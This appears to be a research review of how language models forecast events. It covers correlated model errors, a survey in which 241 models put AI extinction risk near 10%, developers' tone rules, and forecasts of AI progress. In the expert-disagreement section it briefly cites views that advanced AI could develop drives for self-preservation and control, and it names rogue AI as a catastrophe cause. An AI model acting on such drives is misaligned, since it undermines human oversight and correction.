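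Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, correlated models' squared errors on questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved after the Claude models' training data ended. The correlation averaged 0.75 between two Claude models and 0.53 between a Claude model and a Qwen model. These averages can be compared because the questions and outcomes were the same for both. Models from one company seem to share more of their errors than models from different companies, although squared errors don't show whether those errors lean towards "yes".

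### What averaging can remove

Correlated errors limit what a user gains by consulting several models. If k forecasters have errors with the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

Dividing k by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent forecasters that would do equally well. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this measure to a 1965 formula from survey statistics. Three models with r = 0.77 are equivalent to 3 / 2.54 ≈ 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit as the number of models grows (1/0.77).

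Three independent computers picking random numbers would also count as 1.2 forecasters by this formula, so the figure doesn't mean that the models are near copies of one another. Averaging the computers' guesses removes two thirds of their variance, the most that three independent sources could achieve. The total error barely falls because most of it comes from uncertainty in the outcomes, which averaging can't reduce.

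Aitchison and colleagues use an older identity to calculate exactly how much averaging helps. The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three models put an event at 60%, 70% and 80%. The variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.007, so the Brier score of their average forecast is about 0.007 better (lower) than the average of their three scores, whether or not the event happens.

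A model that disagrees with the others can therefore be valuable. When Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best combination of five forecasts, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the remaining models could replace them.

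The same limit affects forecasts made without language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models that supplied US public-health forecasts of COVID-19 cases. Combining them improved on the baseline by 34%, whereas combining unbiased models with independent errors would have improved on it by 97%. The problem will not necessarily shrink as language models improve. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, cites a comparison of more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most correlated errors.

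Averaging doesn't reduce a lean that all the models share. The average of Spiro's three models has a signed error of (0.118 + 0.071 + 0.140)/3 ≈ +0.11, which is worse than Claude's alone. Averaging a hundred similar models would leave the same lean, and their agreement could make the forecast look more trustworthy than it is. The lean is also hard to notice in the Brier score, because a lean of 0.11 adds only about 0.012 (0.11²). Removing it requires something that pushes the other way, such as a model that errs towards "no", a correction based on past errors about the same topic, or a reversed version of each question.

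### Did the models learn the lean from people?

Across Spiro's five topics, the correlation between the models' signed errors and the human crowd's was 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release. Those forecasters couldn't have consulted ChatGPT or its rivals, so Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text.

This argument is also weaker because the models and the people were judged against the same outcomes. If unusually few of the 16 technology events happened, both would look too hopeful about technology, even if neither had learned from the other. The correlation also depends heavily on the technology questions, and falls to 0.55 without them.

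For questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have noticed the models' overconfidence and corrected for it, but says the change may also be noise. Another possible explanation is that Spiro compared both periods with a single set of model errors. If that set covers both periods, it must come mostly from the earlier questions, so the earlier human errors share most of their outcomes with the models' errors, and the later ones share few. That alone would make the first correlation higher than the second.

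It is still plausible that models inherit the lean in human forecasts, which may come from the timing of rewards. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) finds that people's forecasts on Metaculus are too high for events that can happen early. On a small set of questions that ask whether an event will not happen, their forecasts are too low. The paper attributes this pattern to a preference for early rewards. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline, so a forecaster who wants points soon has a reason to raise the probability. The distortion should grow with the time to the deadline, which is often long for questions about AI. A model that learned from such forecasts could copy the lean even if it gains nothing from earning points early.

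Models can also pick up human errors directly, by reading other people's forecasts. When Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median forecast, both models moved towards it, and moved further when they had started further away. Their Brier scores improved, from 0.17 to 0.14 for GPT-4 and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Claude 2. But a model that defers to the crowd will also take on any bias the crowd has.

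### Have human forecasters picked up the models' errors?

Spiro also tested for influence in the other direction, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out. For each one, Spiro took the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 and its first after 1 February 2023, and checked whether it had moved towards the three models' forecasts. It had, slightly (r = 0.20). But both the crowd and the models could have been moving towards the truth, so Spiro separated the two influences:

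shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − old forecast).

The last coefficient measures how far the crowd's forecast moves toward the models' forecast. If the crowd was at 40% and the models were at 60%, a coefficient of 0.023 would move the crowd an extra 0.5 percentage points toward the models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to +0.073, so the true effect in this example could be zero, or a move of up to about 1.5 points toward the models.

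The test had only 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of the estimated size about three times in four. Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need around 500 questions. An effect was also hard to find on Metaculus because the site attracts skilled forecasters and a median hardly moves if only a few of them copy a chatbot.

The result also doesn't show how much models influence forecasters now, because the second forecast comes from about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had built it into their forecasting and Spiro's three models didn't yet exist. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a trial with 991 people in which access to a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made forecasts 24–28% more accurate, so people do use a model's help when they have it. Comparing the average signed errors of people with and without such an assistant would show whether they also adopt its bias.

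## What 241 models say about the risk of human extinction

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against the outcome, so researchers compare models' forecasts with people's. In November 2026, 241 language models estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similar catastrophe at about 10%. That is twice the median estimate of AI researchers, but well below their mean. The models' estimates also varied much less than the AI researchers' did, possibly because the models learned from the same published estimates.

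### How Kauk asked the question

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) takes its question word for word from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question has no deadline, so a catastrophe in 2300 counts as much as one in 2030.

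Each model also had to give a range that it was 90% confident contained the probability, explain its answer in up to 150 words, and choose the most likely main cause from four options:

- malicious use, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems
- organisational failures, such as accidents, leaks and ignored warnings
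- rogue AI, meaning that people lose control of systems much more intelligent than themselves.

Kauk found the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers access to models from many developers. He excluded those built for narrower jobs such as coding, role-play or making images, which left 241 general-purpose models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from none to maximum, and averaged the five answers. The models had no web access and no instructions beyond the question. The 3,330 requests cost about $35.

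Averaging five answers made the results more reliable. Lasting differences between models or settings accounted for 85% of the variation in the averages, but only about 54% of the variation in single answers. A user who asks a model this question twice may get noticeably different numbers.

At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. They named rogue AI as the main cause in 88% of answers and an AI race in 10%, and almost never chose the other two causes. The wording may have encouraged this, since losing control of AI is close to what disempowerment means in the question.

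### Which models gave higher estimates

Kauk reports the differences between models as odds ratios. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and an odds ratio of 1.29 multiplies those odds by 1.29, which raises the probability to 12.5%. The table applies each ratio to a model that would otherwise answer 10%.

| Difference | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
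| Ten times the price | 1.29 (1.16–1.43) | 12.5% |
| Chinese instead of US developer | 1.25 (1.03–1.52) | 12.2% |
| Released a year later | 1.06 (0.92–1.22) | 10.5% |
| No reasoning instead of medium | 1.05 (1.00–1.11) | 10.4% |
| Maximum reasoning instead of medium | 1.07 (0.99–1.15) | 10.6% |

Price has the clearest effect. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those priced at $16. Kauk treats price as a rough guide to ability because more expensive models are usually more capable.

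The evidence for a regional difference is weaker. When Kauk compared models from US, Chinese and other developers in a single test, their estimates did not differ significantly (p = 0.069). The direction of the difference is still interesting, because Chinese news coverage of AI is less negative than North American coverage, so a Chinese model that copied its local press would have stated a lower risk. However, Kauk asked the models only in English.

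More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates but widened their ranges. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper end of the range was 1.5 percentage points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting. Because human extinction can happen only once, the range is best read as how far a model's estimate might move with better information.

Estimates from newer models varied less than those from older models, but were not higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released on or after that date.

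### Comparison with AI researchers

The human answers come from the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each respondent who was asked about extinction answered one of three versions of the question, and Kauk used the general version.

| Who answered | Version of the question | Median | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | General | 10.0% | 10.2% | 4.6 |
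| 1,321 AI researchers | General | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 |
| 661 AI researchers | Caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
| 655 AI researchers | Within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

The models look pessimistic compared with the researchers' median estimate but optimistic compared with their mean. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. The middle 90% of researchers' answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%.

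The median shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is the better summary for someone who considers every researcher equally likely to be right, because averaging their probabilities then gives the overall probability of the event. On that view, the models' estimate is about six percentage points too low.

The difference in spread is much larger than either of these gaps. Part of it comes from Kauk's method, since each model's estimate is an average of five answers and each researcher's is a single answer. If 54% of the variance in the models' single answers comes from lasting differences between models and 46% from chance, averaging five answers leaves 0.54 + 0.46/5 ≈ 0.63 of the variance. The models' single answers would then have a standard deviation of about 4.6/√0.63 ≈ 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' standard deviation.

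The models' 10% may also be high partly because of how Kauk worded his prompt. It described the four causes, with examples such as engineered pathogens and automated warfare, and vivid examples can make an event seem more likely. In the survey, the version that mentioned losing control had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the broader version, even though a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it.

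Yes-bias could raise the estimate too, because the question names only the bad outcome. Another part of the survey suggests that this kind of wording affects people's answers. Researchers assumed that very advanced AI would exist and divided 100% between outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, was 9%, compared with 16.2% when the general question asked only about extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5% both times. Kauk could test the models for the same effect by asking them to divide 100% between outcomes, or by asking for the probability that the catastrophe never happens.

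The models could look complacent or alarmist depending on which people they are compared with, and that choice matters even more than the choice of average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they answered more than two years after the researchers' survey. Kauk also cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and specialists differed about tenfold on existential risk.

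### Why the missing spread matters

Some of the researchers' disagreement reflects different views of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs, so an average of the two may describe neither. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people could switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

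Some of the disagreement is poorly informed, though. Field found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. People are also unreliable at estimating small probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. A narrower spread among models could partly reflect fewer careless errors.

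But the spread is useful to anyone planning for the worst cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 70%, and an 80% chance that the optimists are right and the risk is 3%. The overall risk is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 3% = 16.4%. Suppose also that the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and that a government could remove the risk with a safeguard that costs 30 units. The expected loss without the safeguard is 16.4 units, so the safeguard isn't worth buying.

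Suppose research could reveal which side is right. The government would then buy the safeguard only if the pessimists were right, and its expected loss would fall to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4 units. The research would be worth up to 8 units. A government that took the models' 10% as settled would see no reason to pay for it, because no result could change its decision.

Asking more models would not recover the missing disagreement, because many of the 241 are versions of one another and most of them probably learned from similar text. Kauk warns that AI systems may give people the false impression that there is a consensus on AI risk.

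Models can describe expert disagreement when the question allows it. In *How AI thinks it might end humans*, Cribb (2026) asked ChatGPT how AI could make people extinct, and the answer included a note that experts disagree about how likely this is, how it might happen and how soon. Someone planning for the worst cases would probably learn more by asking a model for the range of expert views and the reasons behind them than by asking for one probability.

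### Where the 10% may come from

Kauk thinks the models' answer is unlikely to be an independent judgement and probably reflects what people have written, shaped by later training. Words such as "survey", "experts", "researchers" or "forecasters" appear in 18% of the explanations. This is a rough measure of recall, because an explanation can mention researchers whose estimates played no part in the answer, and a model can reproduce a published figure without mentioning its source. The models also had to give the probability before the explanation, so the explanation may justify a number already given.

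The published answer to the same question was 5% or 16.2%, so the models were not simply repeating it. But 10% is the median for the version about losing control, and it is also a common round number in public debate. For example, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one such estimate in September, too late to affect most of the models, but many similar figures were already in circulation.

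Kauk also raises the possibility that models are starting to draw on information about their own abilities. He cites research in which models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly, and could describe tendencies they had acquired in training. If their estimates reflect their own abilities, more capable models might reasonably give a higher risk of extinction. The more expensive models did give higher estimates.

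The effect of release date gives this explanation less support. At the same price, a newer model is usually more capable than an older one, so estimates should rise with release date too. The measured rise was small and could be zero, although the confidence interval allows for an increase from 10% to about 12% over a year. More expensive models may also give higher risk estimates because they retain more of what people have written about AI risk. Even an accurate view of its own abilities would give a model little evidence about future systems or how well governments will control them.

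Kauk notes that his survey was limited to one English prompt, one service and the default settings. He also cautions that the models may have seen the question and its published answers in training, and that their outputs are not beliefs. He suggests varying the wording, language and context to test how consistently models answer 10%, and repeating the survey as new models appear. Researchers could also compare the stated risks with the models' measured abilities instead of their price.

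His most informative proposal is to withhold published estimates from a model's training text. If the model still answered about 10%, it could not have copied the number, though it might have inferred it from warnings and arguments about AI. If its answers scattered widely, recall would better explain why existing models answer about 10%. The test would need a much narrower filter than Tice and colleagues' blocklist. It would also be expensive, because the model would have to be capable enough to give a meaningful estimate without those figures.

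### Developers' rules for discussing AI

Developers could also influence the answer through the rules they train models to follow. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), tells the assistant to "be rationally optimistic" and to draw inspiration from how technology has created opportunity and abundance. The same passage tells it not to sugar-coat things. Other rules require it to get facts right and to hedge when it lacks confidence.

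In *The Atlantic* in December 2025, the journalist Vauhini Vara criticised the passage. Her article, *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism*, reports that OpenAI added the line about technology in September 2025, and argues that the line conflicts with an older rule to "assume an objective point of view". OpenAI has since revised the document. The summary of the August changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but not the passage on optimism.

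*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) emphasizes accuracy more than hope. It asks Claude to be calibrated even when this conflicts with official positions, and it treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as dishonest. It also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and to avoid pushing its many users towards the same opinions. That last aim is hard to reconcile with nearly all models giving the same number, although Claude would be following the rule if it explained how much experts disagree.

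Neither company's rules, as described here, set a probability of human extinction, and a rule about tone doesn't necessarily change the probability a model gives. Models also don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke the rule on rational optimism by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement.

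Since models from 33 developers gave similar answers, one company's rules are unlikely to be the main cause. The main cause could be a practice common across the industry, such as training models to acknowledge risks without sounding alarmist. Kauk has released his data, so other researchers could check whether estimates from OpenAI's models fell after September 2025 compared with those from other developers' models. A fall would suggest that the new line had some effect, though OpenAI changed many other things in its models over the same period.

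### Warm attitudes and a 10% risk

Models have also expressed more positive attitudes to advanced AI than people have. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) asked seven models 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and apply knowledge across many fields as people can. The questions covered excitement, trust, safety, jobs, privacy and the chance that AGI would dominate people. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the models averaged 3.77, ranging from 3.32 for Google's Bard to 4.12 for GPT-4. Three groups of people averaged 2.97, almost exactly neutral.

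The comparison is weak evidence about models or people in general. The three groups included only 337 people in total, mostly from Serbia, and many were aged 18–24. All seven models date from 2023. The researchers questioned each model on three consecutive days, and the largest change in a model's total was 16 points out of a possible 195, or about 0.4 on the five-point scale. That is smaller than the gap between the average model and the average person, but large enough to change how some models ranked.

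Bojić and colleagues suggest that positive training text, later training or developers' commercial interests could explain the models' favourable answers, but they didn't test these explanations. In *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, a 2026 account of the project, Bojić recalls a student noticing that commercial models seemed more favourable to AGI than open-source ones. He adds that the study doesn't show deliberate manipulation.

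The published averages don't support the student's observation. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard and Perplexity's model average 3.69, while the three downloadable models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and Mixtral) average 3.86. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 4.11, almost the same as GPT-4. With so few models, the difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to attribute the models' warmth to commercial interests.

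A forecaster can feel positive about AI and still see a 10% risk of catastrophe, because most attitude questions are about typical or overall effects, while the extinction question is about one extreme outcome. For example, a forecaster who gives AI a 70% chance of making life much better, a 20% chance of changing little and a 10% chance of causing extinction could truthfully say she is excited about it, and could also consider the risk unacceptable.

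Many AI researchers hold this combination of views. In the 2023 survey, 68.3% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A researcher's optimism about AI is therefore a poor guide to the risk they would state.

Models' attitudes also vary with the subject. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models share people's tendency to blame driverless cars more than human drivers for the same harm. A model could express enthusiasm about AGI, harsh judgment of a driverless car's mistake and moderate worry about extinction without having a single level of optimism about AI that explains all three.

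Bojić and colleagues tested models almost three years before Kauk did, so comparing the two studies can't show how models' attitudes to AI relate to the extinction risks they give. Asking the same current models both sets of questions would show this. If the models with more positive attitudes also gave lower extinction risks, a general attitude to AI might be influencing their forecasts. If there was no such pattern, surveying models' attitudes would be a poor way to look for optimism about risk.

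## Predictions of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because new systems and scores appear every few months. In the most direct test, researchers asked models to predict the results of individual machine-learning experiments. The models often misjudged the size of a change, but they did not systematically predict better results than occurred. The human forecasts of AI progress in models' training data have recently been too low more often than too high, although this depends on the measure. Models may also expect too little progress because their knowledge is out of date.

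### Predicting single experiments

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading models predict the effect of changing a machine-learning program. The eight tasks came from past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and included identifying dog breeds, estimating taxi fares and predicting whether strangers would grant a request for free pizza. For each task, the researchers started from a program that scored near the middle of the contest's leaderboard, so that changes could raise or lower its score.

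Three of the models proposed changes, wrote the code and ran it. The researchers asked for improvements half the time, and otherwise for plausible changes that would worsen the score. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 added a second model and averaged its predictions with the first one's, which cut the program's error from 0.432 to 0.361. This produced 288 ideas, and 269 remained after the researchers excluded failed runs and unusable predictions.

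All five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and score, and the proposed change. Because the tasks use different scoring systems, the researchers divided every score change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on the same task. Positive score changes are improvements.

For each model, they fitted a straight line to its predicted changes as a function of the actual ones. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual changes explain. The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change rises by 1σ. The last column below gives the reverse, which is how much the actual change rises, on average, when the prediction rises by 1σ. It equals R² divided by the slope, so it follows from the published figures.

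| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope | Slope with the axes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Even the best model was sometimes badly wrong. GPT-6 Astra proposed a change to the dog-breed program that it expected to lower the score, and Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29σ. The score instead rose by 1σ.

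### What the intercept and slope show

The intercept is the fitted line's estimate of the average prediction for changes that made no difference. A model that was optimistic about machine-learning research would predict that such changes help, so its intercept would be positive. All five intercepts were close to zero.

A zero intercept does not quite rule out a lean, because the average signed error also depends on the slope:

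average signed error = intercept + (slope − 1) × average actual change.

Opus 5.5 would have been too pessimistic by about 0.04σ if the ideas had improved scores by 0.1σ on average, and too optimistic by the same amount if they had worsened scores by 0.1σ. The researchers asked for equal numbers of good and bad ideas, so the average change was probably small, and any bias in its predictions was probably even smaller. However, the prompt also reminded the models that changes sometimes make things worse and told them to predict honestly. People who ask a chatbot about their research plans rarely add such a reminder.

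All five slopes are below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. The models underestimated large losses as well as large gains, so this isn't pessimism. We should expect the same from any forecaster who lacks some of the relevant information.

Suppose two independent factors each raise or lower a score by 1 point with equal probability, and a forecaster can see only the first. The best prediction is +1 or −1, depending on that factor. When both factors are favourable, the score rises by 2 but the forecaster predicts only 1, so the slope of predicted change against actual change is 0.5. The predictions are still right on average, because a prediction of +1 is followed equally often by a change of 0 and a change of +2.

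A forecaster who makes the best use of limited information has a slope equal to its R². All five models have slopes above their R², so their predictions were more extreme than their information justified. The swapped slopes also show this. For each 1σ increase in Opus 5.5's prediction, the actual change rose by only about 0.8σ. Because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, random variation between training runs also lowers the original slope, but it does not bias the swapped one.

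This exaggeration could make forecasts optimistic in practice. A research system that runs only the ideas it rates most highly will mostly run ideas with large predicted gains. If the swapped slope holds for those ideas, Opus 5.5 would overestimate their gains by about a quarter, and Kimi K3 by about 60%.

Bansal and colleagues contrast their result with social science, where models overestimate the size of effects. In 70 survey experiments run in the United States, GPT-4's predictions matched the pattern of the real effects about as well as pooled human forecasts did, but were too large. The contrast may be smaller than it seems, because the models in the machine-learning test also exaggerated once the axes are swapped. The methods also differed, since GPT-4 simulated people's answers under each condition rather than stating effect sizes, which the researchers calculated from the differences.

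The models did not favour their own ideas either. Bansal and colleagues compared each model's prediction for its own idea with the other four models' predictions for the same idea, after adjusting for each model's fitted line. The average preference was 0.01σ, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06σ to +0.08σ. This comparison could not detect optimism shared by all five models about model-written ideas, but the intercepts near zero suggest there was little.

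### From one experiment to a whole field

A forecaster who could perfectly predict the result of any single experiment still would not know how fast AI will advance. Researchers keep the changes that work and discard the others. Suppose every idea is equally likely to raise a score by 1 point or lower it by 1. A forecaster who predicts an average change of zero is unbiased. But a team that tests ten ideas and keeps the five that work gains 5 points, if the gains add up. The pace of the field therefore depends heavily on how many experiments researchers run, how much computing power they have and how much money investors provide.

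Small errors also compound. If fifty successive improvements each make training 2% more efficient, the total gain is 169%. A forecaster who expected 1.2% from each, in line with a slope of 0.6, would predict a total gain of only 82%.

The experiments were also small. Each run had to finish within 15 minutes, and none involved training a large language model. Leading laboratories make their biggest advances with far larger runs, and there are fewer past examples of those to learn from.

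A model asked when AI will reach some milestone can draw on the trends and predictions in its training text, so errors in human forecasts matter too. It probably does not work out the date by adding up individual experiments.

### How people's forecasts turned out

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three quarters also saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

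| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
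| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, though four of the five were slightly or clearly too low. The revenue forecast was only about half the outcome. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

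Unusually enthusiastic people underestimated AI revenue. They also overestimated public concern about AI, perhaps because people who think about AI all day overestimate how much others think about it.

The forecasters also underestimated the risk that AI would help with weapons. The survey asked whether OpenAI's risk ratings for its models would rise in three categories. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average signed error was −0.48. Three related outcomes can't establish a bias, but people who worry about extinction in general can still underestimate a particular risk, as the forecasters did with weapons.

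AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Three staff members of the organisation, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 ranked forecasters. Their worst results relative to other forecasters came from expecting too much progress, on SWE-bench Verified for one and RE-Bench for the other two.

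Forecasters made different errors in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 AI questions had clear answers. Overall, the forecasts were not biased in either direction. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, though this could have been chance.

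So forecasts of economic measures may have gone from too high to too low within a few years. Most of the tournament's questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, while the 2025 survey covered a year in which the three companies' revenue grew almost fivefold. A model that learned only from the tournament might learn to doubt economic forecasts that soon proved far too low. Technology tended to arrive early in Spiro's Metaculus questions, but there were too few of them to settle the matter.

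### Forecasting the length of tasks

Many recent forecasts use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. Neither horizon measures how long a model can work alone. The tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

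In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long the 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

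Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, she predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she raised her forecast because progress might have sped up. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

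METR published its next set of results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the results show that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure refers to the usual 50% success rate, it is near the top of Cotra's range.

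METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months from its level in May, it would reach nearly 14 hours by the end of December, about four times the experts' median forecast.

Some of this apparent pessimism may come from changes in the measure. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November results include longer tasks. METR (2026) also describes a correction to the analysis that reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

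Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models' results on two earlier versions of METR's test. A doubling on the older version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the newer one. A forecaster who correctly predicted an eightfold rise on the older version would have looked too pessimistic on the newer one, where the rise would have been about twelvefold. Because the comparison covered only seven models, the true difference between versions could be much smaller. Costa also found that 52 of 71 measurements in a sample of evidence on AI progress came from METR's programme, so several surprises in that evidence may share one source of error.

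The opposite complaint is that time horizons make AI look more useful than it is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are above 100. METR gives some reason to expect a gap when it explains that its tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

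Naam's figures show how much a forecast of benchmark progress can differ from a forecast of useful work, not that forecasters overestimated progress on the benchmark. A forecaster could have underestimated progress on METR's tasks and still have expected AI to automate research too soon.

### Are AI experts selected for optimism?

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* gives a reason to expect AI researchers to predict progress sooner than it will happen. People's views about AI depend partly on what they know and partly on their general optimism. Those who expect rapid progress are more likely to choose a career in AI. So AI researchers would tend to give earlier dates than equally well-informed people chosen at random. The effect should be stronger among those who work on AGI, since few people would devote themselves to a goal they thought was centuries away.

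AI and AGI researchers make most of the public predictions about AI progress, including 29 of the 41 statements since 2000 in the collection that AI Impacts analysed. AGI researchers typically gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than people outside the field. A language model that treated each published prediction as equal evidence would give the researchers' views weight far out of proportion to their number.

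AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could explain the same gaps. People who know more about AI may expect it sooner because they are right. The gaps therefore give an upper bound on the selection bias rather than an estimate of it.

The 2026 panel suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation. The median forecast for when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters qualify by their record of accuracy, not by choosing to work on AI, yet they gave the earliest date. They were also the most likely to expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, at 69.8%, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. However, the experts included economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, so a panel of AI developers might have been more optimistic.

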